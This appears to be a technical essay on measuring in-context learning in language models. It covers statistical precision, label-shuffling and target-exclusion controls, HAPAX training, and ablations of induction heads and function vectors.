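Most testers want to know whether one model is better than another, and for this they can cancel out much of the noise by giving both models identical prompts, with the same queries and the same demonstrations in the same order. A misleading set then tends to hurt both models. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

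Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the last term is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts.

Suppose model A gets 20% of 200 prompts right and model B gets 15%. If the two models had separate sets of 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points, and the 5-point lead would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Now suppose they had the same 200 prompts, each with its own demonstrations, and both models were right on 12%, only A on 8% and only B on 3%. The standard error falls to √((0.11 − 0.05²)/200), or 2.3 points, which makes the same lead just significant. This gain in precision requires no extra prompts, but the tester has to save the result for each prompt as well as the average.

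Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that two typical models had to differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the result to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over several answers per problem lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. A probe scored on the most probable token gives the same answer each time for a given prompt, but averaging each query over several demonstration sets should work in much the same way.

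The bootstrap is a convenient way to get an interval for a more complicated average. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the existing results, with replacement, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the average of that sample. After repeating both steps thousands of times, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. What to resample depends on what the tester wants to generalize to. In one experiment with several trained models and many prompts, Tong and colleagues resampled whole model seeds and prompt seeds, which keeps results that share a seed together.

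Resampling the tasks in a suite shows how much a result depends on which tasks the suite includes. The nineteen differences between Sabry and Belz's natural-text and forward-copy models average 4.8 points, and resampling them gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 8 points. This interval is much wider than the one for the draw of demonstrations because the differences range from −1.8 to +21.4 points. It is probably still too narrow, because resampling treats the tasks as independent, while the suite contains groups of closely related tasks, such as "first of three" and "first of five".

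Even a precisely estimated mean doesn't show how poorly a model can score with an individual prompt. Two models can both average 60% over ten demonstration sets, one scoring between 57% and 63% and the other between 20% and 80%. The second would be much riskier for anyone who has to pick one set and keep it. Testers who use shared sets should therefore report the standard deviation and the worst score along with the mean. They should also give the number of sets, because the worst score depends on it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of three is on average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of ten is 1.5 below.

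## Does a correct answer show that the model learned from the examples?

Averaging over many draws makes a score precise, but it doesn't show where the correct answers came from. A tendency such as copying the first word of the query raises the score in every draw, so averaging doesn't remove the effect. To find out what the examples contributed, testers have to change the prompt to remove one possible source of correct answers while keeping the others.

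### Recognizing a task and learning one

Researchers distinguish task recognition, where the demonstrations only show which familiar task the tester wants, from task learning, where the model gets the mapping itself from the prompt. A model that sees "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" and then answers "Cairo" for Egypt has recognized a task, because neither demonstration contains anything about Egypt. If the demonstrations label fruits "foo" and animals "bar", the model must learn the labels from the prompt, though it still relies on its training to know that an apple is a fruit.

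One theory, which *Beyond Prediction* traces back to a paper from 2021, treats in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. The model behaves as if it weighed up possible rules f:

P(y | demonstrations, x′) = Σ P(f | demonstrations) × P(y | f, x′)

In pure recognition, the sum runs over rules that the model acquired in training, and the demonstrations only shift probability among them. Learning could work the same way with a much larger set of rules, such as every way of assigning two made-up labels to two categories. On this view, recognition and learning differ in degree. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) puts a third category between the two, in which the model combines familiar rules in a new way.

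The debate began in 2022, when Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones from the same set. Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell surprisingly little. They concluded that demonstrations help largely by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Yoo and colleagues replied the same year that the importance of correct labels varies a lot with the experimental setup.

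In 2023, Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning by comparing three kinds of demonstrations. Some had correct labels. Others had random labels, which allow only recognition, or abstract symbols in place of the labels, which require learning. Recognition worked even in small models and improved little with model size or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both.

Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models follow the examples or the usual meanings of the labels by flipping the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Large models tended to follow the flipped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. Sabry and Belz use this result to explain why their models' responses to wrong answers differ with model size.

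Later results on small models differ. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped labels, such as "non-hate" for "hate", and counted the swapped labels as correct. The demonstrations helped all the models, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which also uses swapped labels, argues that small models cannot flip the labels' meanings. These results may be compatible. If a model's accuracy on swapped labels rises from 10% to 30%, it has learned something from the prompt, but it still gives the familiar label most of the time.

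### Leaving out the demonstrations

The simplest control is to give the model the query alone. On the six tasks that Todd and colleagues chose to represent their suite, GPT-J scored 5.5% this way, GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) scored 6.7%, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 8.2%.

These figures cover only queries that the same model had answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so the 5.5% means that GPT-J still answered about one in eighteen of them correctly without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include the other queries.

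The demonstrations clearly matter, then, but this control can't show whether the model recognized the task or learned it. A prompt that contains only "Q: France" and "A:" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a capital, so even a model that can name every capital will probably write something else. A high score without demonstrations is more informative, because it shows that the model tends to give the expected output by default. Sabry and Belz report no such test, so it is unclear how often their models would copy the first word of a list without any examples.

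### Shuffling the answers

Label permutation shuffles the outputs among the demonstrations. A prompt about capitals might contain "France → Tokyo", "Japan → Cairo" and "Egypt → Paris". These pairs no longer show the rule, but they still show that inputs are countries, outputs are capital cities, and how the answer should be formatted.

Recognizing the task is often enough for a model that can already recall the capitals. GPT-J scored 5.5% without demonstrations and 39.1% on the same queries when the answers in the demonstrations were shuffled. With shuffled answers, GPT-NeoX scored 32.5% and the large Llama 2 scored 52.3%. Since the pairs were wrong, most of the improvement must come from recognizing the task. The largest model kept the most correct answers, so a small loss from shuffling can mean that a model is good at recognizing the task, and not necessarily that it is weak.

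Sabry and Belz shuffled the outputs in their 10-shot prompts and ran all twelve models again. The table shows the composite score with correct pairs, then with shuffled ones.

| Training text | 0.13 billion weights | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 5.3 → 5.4 | 9.6 → 9.0 | 20.0 → 17.4 |
| Forward copy | 4.1 → 4.3 | 7.8 → 7.6 | 15.2 → 12.6 |
| Backward copy | 3.8 → 4.1 | 8.4 → 8.1 | 14.7 → 11.9 |
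| Mixed copy | 5.2 → 5.2 | 10.4 → 9.7 | 14.9 → 12.4 |

The largest natural-text model kept 87% of its score when the demonstrations no longer showed any rule, and the smallest models' scores did not drop at all. Sabry and Belz suggest that the smallest models rely more on knowledge from training. A simpler explanation is that a model with a composite score of 5% can hardly do the tasks, so its score cannot fall much. Sabry and Belz also describe a clear decline at 0.5 billion weights, but the losses there are only 0.2 to 0.7 points.

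The ranking of the models stays largely the same after the shuffling. Sabry and Belz count this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally be a reason for concern. The natural-text model with 1 billion weights leads the forward-copy model by 4.8 points whether the pairs are correct or wrong. All four models of this size score between 2.5 and 2.8 points lower when the pairs are wrong. If that loss measures how much a model gains from the correct pairing, the four kinds of training text made almost no difference to that gain, and the natural-text model's lead comes from something else.

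The 1-shot results support the same conclusion. The largest natural-text model scored 9.8% with one correct demonstration, 17.4% with ten shuffled ones and 20.0% with ten correct ones. About three quarters of the improvement from one demonstration to ten therefore doesn't depend on the pairs being correct. The share is even larger on "capitalize", where the three scores were 4.4%, 49.3% and 54.8%.

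Scores can stay high after shuffling for at least two reasons. One is that the demonstrations still help the model by showing the form of the answer. On "capitalize", the shuffled prompt contains the same ten outputs, each beginning with a capital letter. A model that picks up this feature and also tends to repeat the query will turn "without" into "Without", even if every demonstration pairs the wrong words.

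The other explanation, a habit of copying the first word, fits the list tasks better. When the outputs of "first of three" are shuffled, the answer to each list is usually a word from some other list, so the prompt hardly ever shows an answer copied from its own list. The natural-text model still gave the first word 54.9% of the time, down from 69.4% with correct pairs. This task and its five-word version account for 57% of the total loss from shuffling across the nineteen tasks, so correct pairs did strengthen the habit, though they don't seem to have created it.

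A tester could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the outputs with something unrelated, such as random numbers. If the model still copied the first word, the copying would not depend on what the outputs look like.

Shuffling also leaves some pairs intact by accident. If the ten outputs include n₁ copies of one answer, n₂ of another and so on, the expected number of pairs that remain correct in a k-shot prompt is

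(n₁² + n₂² + …) / k

When all ten outputs differ, a random shuffle leaves an average of one input with its correct output. The average is 2.4 in the earlier word-length example, where four of the ten answers were 7 and two were 5, and it is 5 when two labels each appear five times. A tester can avoid most of the problem by rejecting any shuffle that leaves a pair intact, but this is impossible if one answer fills more than half of the demonstrations.

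If a model still answers correctly when shuffling has left every example with a wrong output, it can do the task without correct pairs, but it may still use them when they are there. Someone who saw "France → Tokyo" and "Japan → Cairo" might well conclude that the list was garbled and answer with the right capital anyway, but the same person might read a correct list carefully.

### Training a model with no reward for copying

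Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead of the prompt. They asked whether a model can still learn to do abstractive tasks, in which the answer isn't in the query, if training gives it little reason to copy. The study first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

Ordinary text is repetitive. Once a chapter of Harry Potter has mentioned "the Dursleys", a model can often predict "Dursleys" after a later "the" from the earlier mention alone. The HAPAX training method stops rewarding such predictions by leaving a token xⱼ out of the loss if the pair (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) has already occurred in the same stretch of text. The model still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The name comes from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

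Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. To check that this reduced copying, they gave both models random sequences of 25 tokens, each followed by the same sequence without its last token, which the models had to supply. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In a separate check, they removed the same number of tokens from a third model's loss, but at random positions. After 5,000 training steps, this model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The decline therefore came from which tokens HAPAX removed, not how many.

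The researchers then tested the two main models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five demonstrations per prompt. They took 26 tasks from Todd and colleagues' suite and added eight in which the model translates a word into English. Removing most of the incentive to copy lowered the average score by about one point, from 20.6% for the ordinary model to 19.5% for the HAPAX model.

### Excluding the correct answer from the demonstrations

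Some of these tasks have very few possible answers. In one, the model has to name the instrument a musician plays, and the data contain only four instruments. If a task has m equally common answers, the probability that the right one appears among five random demonstrations is

1 − (1 − 1/m)⁵

or 97% for two answers, 76% for four and 18% for twenty-six. A model that repeats one of the outputs it has just seen will then often be right without having understood anything.

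Target exclusion prevents this. For each query, the program draws only demonstrations whose output differs from the correct answer. The ordinary model's score fell from 20.6% to 15.1% with this change, while the HAPAX model's rose from 19.5% to 22.1%, reversing their order. The table shows the scores by type of task, with the ordinary model first in each pair.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Standard prompts | Correct answer excluded |
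|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length | 8 | 28.6 and 27.3 | 25.7 and 31.7 |
| Grammar and word meaning | 4 | 30.3 and 39.8 | 30.3 and 39.9 |
| Knowledge and series | 11 | 18.1 and 18.8 | 12.4 and 21.4 |
| Translation | 8 | 4.3 and 6.1 | 4.3 and 6.1 |
| Sentences and questions | 3 | 39.2 and 9.4 | 4.7 and 18.1 |
| All | 34 | 20.6 and 19.5 | 15.1 and 22.1 |

The last group contains only three tasks: labeling movie reviews as positive or negative, sorting news stories by topic, and answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. These three account for 55% of the ordinary model's loss, and most of the rest comes from the knowledge tasks. The ordinary model's narrow lead on standard prompts also comes from these three tasks. On the other 31, the HAPAX model was already ahead, 20.4% to 18.8%.

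Scores on single tasks can fall sharply when the target is excluded from the demonstrations. The ordinary model's score fell from 23.9% to 0.0% on musicians' instruments, from 18.5% to 0.4% on people's occupations, and from 11.9% to 0.3% on "capitalize second letter", where four letters make up about 60% of the answers. On capitalizing a word's last letter, it fell from 9.3% to 3.1%. Sabry and Belz's models also scored below 10% on that task, and Sabry and Belz didn't exclude the target, so some of those points may well come from repeating letters in the demonstrations.

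Target exclusion has its own serious flaw when a task has few possible answers. If the query is a positive movie review, all five demonstrations must be negative, and a sensible learner would conclude that the answer is always "negative". The ordinary model's fall from 64.6% to 2.7% on this task therefore doesn't prove that it can't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

A model may also do better on the test by avoiding answers it has already seen, which HAPAX training could encourage. In the multiple-choice task, for example, a model could ignore the question and pick at random among the letters that haven't appeared in the demonstrations. If the five letters are equally common, it would be right 20% of the time on standard prompts, but about 59% of the time when the correct letter is excluded from the demonstrations, because the demonstrations would then rule out most of the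 wrong letters.

A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, fits this pattern. When the answer was excluded, the HAPAX model's score rose from 17.0% to 44.3% on the multiple-choice task and from 28.8% to 86.7% on movie reviews. If it could judge reviews that well, it should have scored much higher than 28.8% on standard prompts, which usually showed both labels. Over all 34 tasks, it beat the other model by 25.2% to 23.0% on standard prompts and by 30.3% to 18.4% with the answer excluded. The test itself probably caused part of the second gap.

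The best evidence comes from tasks whose answers almost never repeat, because exclusion changes nothing there and neither model can gain by repeating or avoiding a label. The smaller HAPAX model gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time and the right plural 76.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the ordinary model. It named 42.3% of capitals on standard prompts, compared with 29.6%. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also removed tokens similar to earlier ones, lost more than half of the training signal and did much worse on average. But it still named 29.1% of capitals, about as many as the ordinary model, so recognizing tasks like these evidently doesn't require much practice in copying.

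How far this generalizes is uncertain, because the main comparison uses only one training run per condition and one demonstration seed. The reported margins of error, about half a point, account only for variation in the choice of queries. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models with other seeds and saw similar trends, but those runs were slightly shorter and used different hardware and a different number format.

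### Using the same queries with different rules

The HAPAX study also includes tasks whose answer is a word from the query, which allow a further test without shuffling. In "first of three", "middle of three" and "last of three", the queries are the same kind of list and only the demonstrated rule differs. A model that ignored the demonstrations would answer the same way in all three tasks. Each answer could be correct under only one of the rules, so the model's three scores could not add up to more than 100%.

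The ordinary model in the HAPAX study scored 94.9% on the first word, 39.7% on the middle one and 65.6% on the last. These scores add up to 200%. A model that ignored the demonstrations could total at most 100%, so this one must have used them to decide which word to give. The three scores of Sabry and Belz's largest natural-text model add up to only 78%, so they are not evidence that it used the demonstrations.

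Both models have about 1 billion weights, so size alone can't explain the difference. The model in the HAPAX study was trained on about twice as much text, which may partly explain it. The HAPAX model's scores were 19.1%, 26.9% and 46.5%, or 92.5% in total. HAPAX training thus preserved performance on the abstractive tasks but badly damaged the ability to pick a word out of the query.

The comparison works with any set of rules that give different answers for the same input, such as "next item" and "previous item". But it shows only that the demonstrations affect the answer. The model could still be choosing between operations it learned in training.

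### Replacing familiar content with invented symbols

A tester can rule out stored knowledge by using content the model has never seen, such as the random strings in ICLEval, the test by Chen and colleagues. ICLEval has 2,040 items, of which 290 test exact copying and the rest test whether a model can find a rule in the examples. The rules include converting records between formats, sorting items and removing duplicates.

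*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, May 2026) reports scores for three fairly small models. Each prompt had 3 to 31 demonstrations, and an answer had to match the correct string exactly. The table shows the scores on some of the tasks, in percent.

| Task | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| String completion | 57 | 90 | 87 |
| Dictionary search | 87 | 92 | 66 |
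| Order check | 98 | 100 | 78 |
| Duplication check | 69 | 73 | 49 |
| Removing duplicates | 75 | 70 | 24 |
| Relation analysis | 47 | 27 | 3 |
| Format check | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| Mean of all twelve tasks | 67 | 65 | 45 |

Answers in the duplication check are either "True" or "False", so Gemma's 49% is no better than guessing. The mean across tasks depends on how the tester weights the items. *When Context Misleads* (2026) divides the same items into 17 tasks instead of 12 and weights every item equally, which would raise Llama's mean from 67% to 69%.

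A low score on such a test doesn't prove that a model failed to learn, either. Gemma scored 7% on the format check with an ordinary prompt, but 85% with a method that processes each demonstration separately, combines the results and chooses from a fixed list of answers. The model evidently got most of what it needed from the demonstrations, but couldn't use it to answer correctly with an ordinary prompt.

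Random strings prevent a model from answering by recalling stored facts, but it can still use skills it learned in training. *Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-aware Demonstrations* (2025) reproduces a sample item that lists friendships between numbers, such as "885 and 823 are friends", and asks for the friends of 885. A model can't have memorized the answer, but it has already learned what "friends" means. Sorting a list and removing duplicates are also common operations in computer code, so a model can recognize them from the examples and apply them to strings it has never seen. A high score on ICLEval therefore shows that the model uses the content of the prompt, but not necessarily that it has learned a new rule.

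Arbitrary labels come closer to testing learning, because training can't have taught the model which made-up label belongs to which category. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes three models with 3 to 4 billion weights that can classify sentences using arbitrary labels from the demonstrations. At the query, certain attention heads match the new sentence's category to the demonstrations and retrieve the corresponding label. When the labels were ordinary words for the categories, the preference for the right answer depended partly on the demonstrations and partly on the meaning of the words. A correct answer to a familiar task can therefore reflect both recognition and learning.

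## Which parts of a model do these tasks depend on?

Researchers can also test where correct answers come from by switching off some of the model's attention heads and running the same prompts again. If the score falls on one task but not on another, the two tasks probably depend on different parts of the model, and an average of their scores mixes different abilities.

### Switching off attention heads

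A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each position in the text. Every attention head adds its output to this list, and later layers work with the sum. In ablation, researchers switch a head off by replacing its output while the model runs. Sabry and Belz replaced it with zeros, while Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, replaced it with the head's average output over many prompts. Using the average usually disrupts the model less, because later layers have adapted to receiving some output from the head, and zeros may be unlike anything they received in training.

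Removing almost any part of a model can lower its score, so researchers also switch off an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. If the score falls by 20 points without the selected heads and by 5 without the random ones, only the 15-point difference is evidence that the selected heads do something special for the task.

A single random set of heads is a poor comparison, though. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used ten random sets, all from the same layers as the selected heads. In one test, models had to continue sequences such as weekdays or numbers. Switching off five selected heads in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion weights, lowered accuracy by 38 points. Switching off the random sets lowered it by 21 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 29.5, so some of them may well have done more damage than the selected heads.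 In OLMo 1B, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, compared with 57.5 for random ones. The selected heads were in the first layer, where any damage affects every later layer.

Xu also found heads in Pythia 1B that attend strongly to the correct next word but don't help the model predict it. In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", these heads attend strongly to "Mary". Switching off the top five raised accuracy by 7 points.

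### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of "sat", the word that followed. The head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's probability.

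Such a head could produce the right answer to some function-style probes even if the model hasn't inferred the rule. The specimen prompt ends with "Q: garden, copper, mouse" and then "A:", so its last token is normally a colon. The most recent earlier colon is the one after "Q", which is followed by "garden". A head that matches only the current token and favors recent matches would therefore promote "garden". That is correct for "first of three" but not for "last of three", and shuffling the demonstrated answers wouldn't change which word the head promotes. A head that also matched the letter before the colon would attend only to the words after each earlier "A:", which are "river", "lamp" and "violin", the answers to other queries.

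This may be why models tend to copy the first word, though no experiment here tests it directly. Şahin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their HAPAX training, which gave a model little reward for copying, lowered accuracy much more on the first of three words than on the last. A tester could check further with a template in which the token before the answer never occurs before an input.

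Olsson and colleagues proposed a much larger role for induction heads. They studied 34 transformers during training and found that these heads formed early and suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. They hypothesized that the same heads can also match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium-strength and correlational for large models.

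### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, instead of by what they attend to. Their method has four steps:

1. They gave the model correct prompts for a task, kept those it answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They gave it prompts with shuffled answers and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average from the correct prompts.
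3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer, averaged the gain over many prompts and tasks, and kept the heads with the largest gains.
4. For each task, they added up the averages of the chosen heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

In symbols, the gain from head a on one shuffled prompt is

gain(a) = P(right answer, with a set to its average) − P(right answer, with a unchanged)

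and the function vector for task t is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on that task:

v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + āₘ(t)

For GPT-J, they kept 10 of the 448 heads and built a function vector from those heads' outputs. They then gave the model a query without demonstrations and added the vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Accuracy on their six representative tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole hidden state instead raised it only to 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered a great deal. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector was lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

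The vectors also work in ordinary sentences, sometimes even when the wording calls for a different task. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence stating that a word "can be understood as a synonym for" another, it produced an antonym 2.4% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 52.7%.

A function vector is an average over many different queries, so it can't contain the answer to a particular one. It also has little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that much of the computation that finds the answer happens before those layers. The vector seems to indicate which task to do, while the model's weights supply the ability to do it. This explains task recognition well, but it is a weaker explanation of how a model could learn a completely new mapping from its prompt.

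### Which heads matter more for few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt compared both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They used 26 of Todd and colleagues' tasks to identify function-vector heads, and tested the effect of removing heads on 19 other tasks, 11 from the same suite and eight new. Each had 100 prompts with ten demonstrations.

They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. One possible reason is that both kinds of head attend to similar positions. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend mostly to the demonstrated outputs, which is also where an induction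 head that matches "A:" would attend.

This correlation can make an ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random ones in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still lowered accuracy considerably. The difference between the two kinds of heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

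The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for raising the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but probably doesn't eliminate it.

Sabry and Belz, by contrast, seem to have found that induction heads matter quite a lot. They removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. Since their models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, they always removed exactly one per layer, or 4–8% of all heads. In the largest natural-text model, they removed 30 heads, only 12 of which had a copying score above zero by their own count. The table shows the relative change in the composite score after removing induction heads, then after removing the same number of random heads.

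| Training text | 0.13 billion weights | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6%, +17.0% | −14.6%, −4.2% | −19.5%, −4.0% |
| Forward copy | −4.9%, +7.3% | −10.3%, +3.8% | −14.5%, −2.6% |
| Backward copy | −5.3%, +5.3% | −8.3%, −1.2% | −12.9%, +0.7% |
| Mixed copy | −19.2%, 0.0% | −12.5%, 0.0% | −8.7%, −4.0% |

Removing induction heads from the largest natural-text model lowered its composite score by 19.5%, from 20.0% to 16.1%. With random heads removed, the score was 19.2%. Sabry and Belz conclude that this model depends more on its induction heads than the copy-trained models do. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from which tasks each model does well on. The five tasks that require reproducing the beginning of the query supply 62% of the natural-text model's score, compared with 56–58% for the other models, so a failure to copy would lower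 its score slightly more. Induction heads also can't explain its whole lead, because it still scored 16.1% without them, compared with 13.0% for the forward-copy model.

The percentages for the smallest models are hard to interpret. Removing twelve random heads from the natural-text model raised its composite by 17.0%, but this was a change from 5.3% to 6.2%, and the removal probably didn't make the model better at in-context learning. If the composite can rise 0.9 points without a real improvement, its fall of 1.2 points after removing induction heads isn't very convincing evidence that the model depends on them.

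### Why the two results need not conflict

Sabry and Belz found that removing induction heads, including those that were also function-vector heads, did more damage than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt found the same until they kept the shared heads. The two studies' results may differ mainly because only Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this overlap.

The tasks also differ. Ten of Sabry and Belz's 19 probes ask for a word from a list, so the model has to copy from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt chose their 11 existing tasks at random from the 37 in Todd and colleagues' summary. About two thirds of those 37 are abstractive, and copying is much less useful for abstractive tasks.

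Size and training probably matter too. Sabry and Belz's largest model is only about as large as the models in which induction heads started to look unimportant, and it was trained on only about 20 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens), but function-vector heads only at around step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). If the amount of text determines when function-vector heads form, Sabry and Belz's models may have had few of them.

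Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, weak induction seems to be enough. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% for induction-type attention at some point in training, but only one did in the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model still developed function-vector heads, and removing them did more damage than removing the heads with the strongest induction-type attention.

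Şahin and colleagues also found that a third kind of head, the previous-token head, was essential in the ordinary model. Removing only the two strongest lowered accuracy to almost zero, while the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually. Previous-token heads support induction heads, but they have other uses, such as combining the fragments of a word that the tokenizer has split. A large drop after an ablation shows that the model depends on a head, but the head may do something general that many tasks require.

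### Measuring in-context learning by the loss on ordinary text

Another reason for the disagreement about induction heads is that researchers measure in-context learning in different ways. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text when it has more of the text to draw on. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Later studies reverse the sign, so that higher is better:

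token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are a model's average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens over many texts. If L₅₀ is 3.2 and L₅₀₀ is 2.7, the difference is 0.5.

This measure has the advantage that nobody has to choose a set of tasks. But by the 500th token, names and phrases have often occurred before, and a model can predict them by copying. HAPAX training left out such tokens, which made up nearly a third of the text. A model can therefore improve a great deal on this measure without getting better at tasks like naming capitals or forming plurals.

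In models with more than 345 million weights, Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Ablating function-vector heads had a larger effect on few-shot accuracy. Studies that each use only one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which heads drive in-context learning.

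The HAPAX experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed how much models learned to copy. The ordinary model's token-loss difference rose suddenly early in training, while the HAPAX model's appeared to get worse. Yet their final average scores on abstractive tasks differed by only about a point. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the token-loss difference using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by copying. The sudden rise disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly on it.

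The overall loss is a similarly poor guide to how well the HAPAX model does on abstractive tasks. After 5,000 training steps, the loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 3.76 for the HAPAX model, and 2.70 for the control model, which had tokens removed from its loss at random. Most of the HAPAX model's extra loss therefore came from not having learned to copy.

### Heads that produce the next item

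Some heads are useful for only one family of tasks. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that turn a number, weekday or month into the next one. To find them, the researchers gave a single head the representation of one token, such as "Monday", and converted the head's output directly into scores for the next token. A head counts as a successor head if its output favors the correct next item for more than half of the tokens in the test set, which includes the numbers 1 to 200.

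Even these heads may cover only part of a task. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a head that gave the next number word in 90.6% of cases, compared with an average of 3.0% for all heads. When its input was a month, it gave an ordinal number one higher than the month's place in the year, rather than the next month. The "next item" probe mixes numbers, letters, weekdays and months, so a single score for it may reflect several mechanisms.

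Different models can also do the same task in different ways, so two models with equal scores on "next item" may have little in common internally. For the sequence task, Xu selected a comparable group of five heads in each of three models. Removing the group lowered the score by 38 points in Pythia 1B and 81 points in OLMo 1B, but by only 2 points in OLMoE, a model that activates about a billion of its 7 billion weights at a time. OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads. Xu tested four tasks in each model, and no two of the twelve combinations matched in both the most important type of head and the rough size of its effect.

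### Doubts about function vectors

More recent work suggests that function vectors are less general than the first results implied. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that useful vectors come mostly from the colons just before the answers, and that the researchers had not gotten function vectors to work in Google's Gemma 3 models without demonstrations.

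Success also varies by task and model. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the past-tense vector worked every time in both an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and a base Mistral model. The capitalization vector worked every time in the Gemma model but only 6% of the time in the Mistral model. When a vector fails, the model may still be able to do the task but represent it in a form that this method doesn't capture.

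Besides the rule, a function vector also contains information about the language and format of the prompts it came from. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that vectors taken from French prompts pushed larger models toward French answers, while vectors from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. If a model's representation of "antonym" includes the language and layout of the demonstrations, that may help explain why changing the template can change a score.

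In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared demonstrations with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They identified the 20 most important attention heads for each method. The two sets shared only 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from about a thousand heads would share fewer than one on average. But the limited overlap means that a function-style probe tests only one of the ways a model can identify a task. A model could do poorly on these probes and still follow instructions for the same tasks well.

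Finally, a vector can raise accuracy without representing the intended rule. A vector that represented "give a neighboring month" would be right about half the time on the "next month" task, so it would look partly successful. Researchers have to examine the wrong answers to detect this.

### Do the tasks measure one ability?

Some evidence suggests that these tasks depend on a shared ability. Todd and colleagues used the same ten attention heads in GPT-J for all their tasks, and vectors built from these heads worked for translation, grammar and facts. Many tasks therefore seem to share a step in which the model identifies what the demonstrations have in common. The later steps and the mistakes vary by task.

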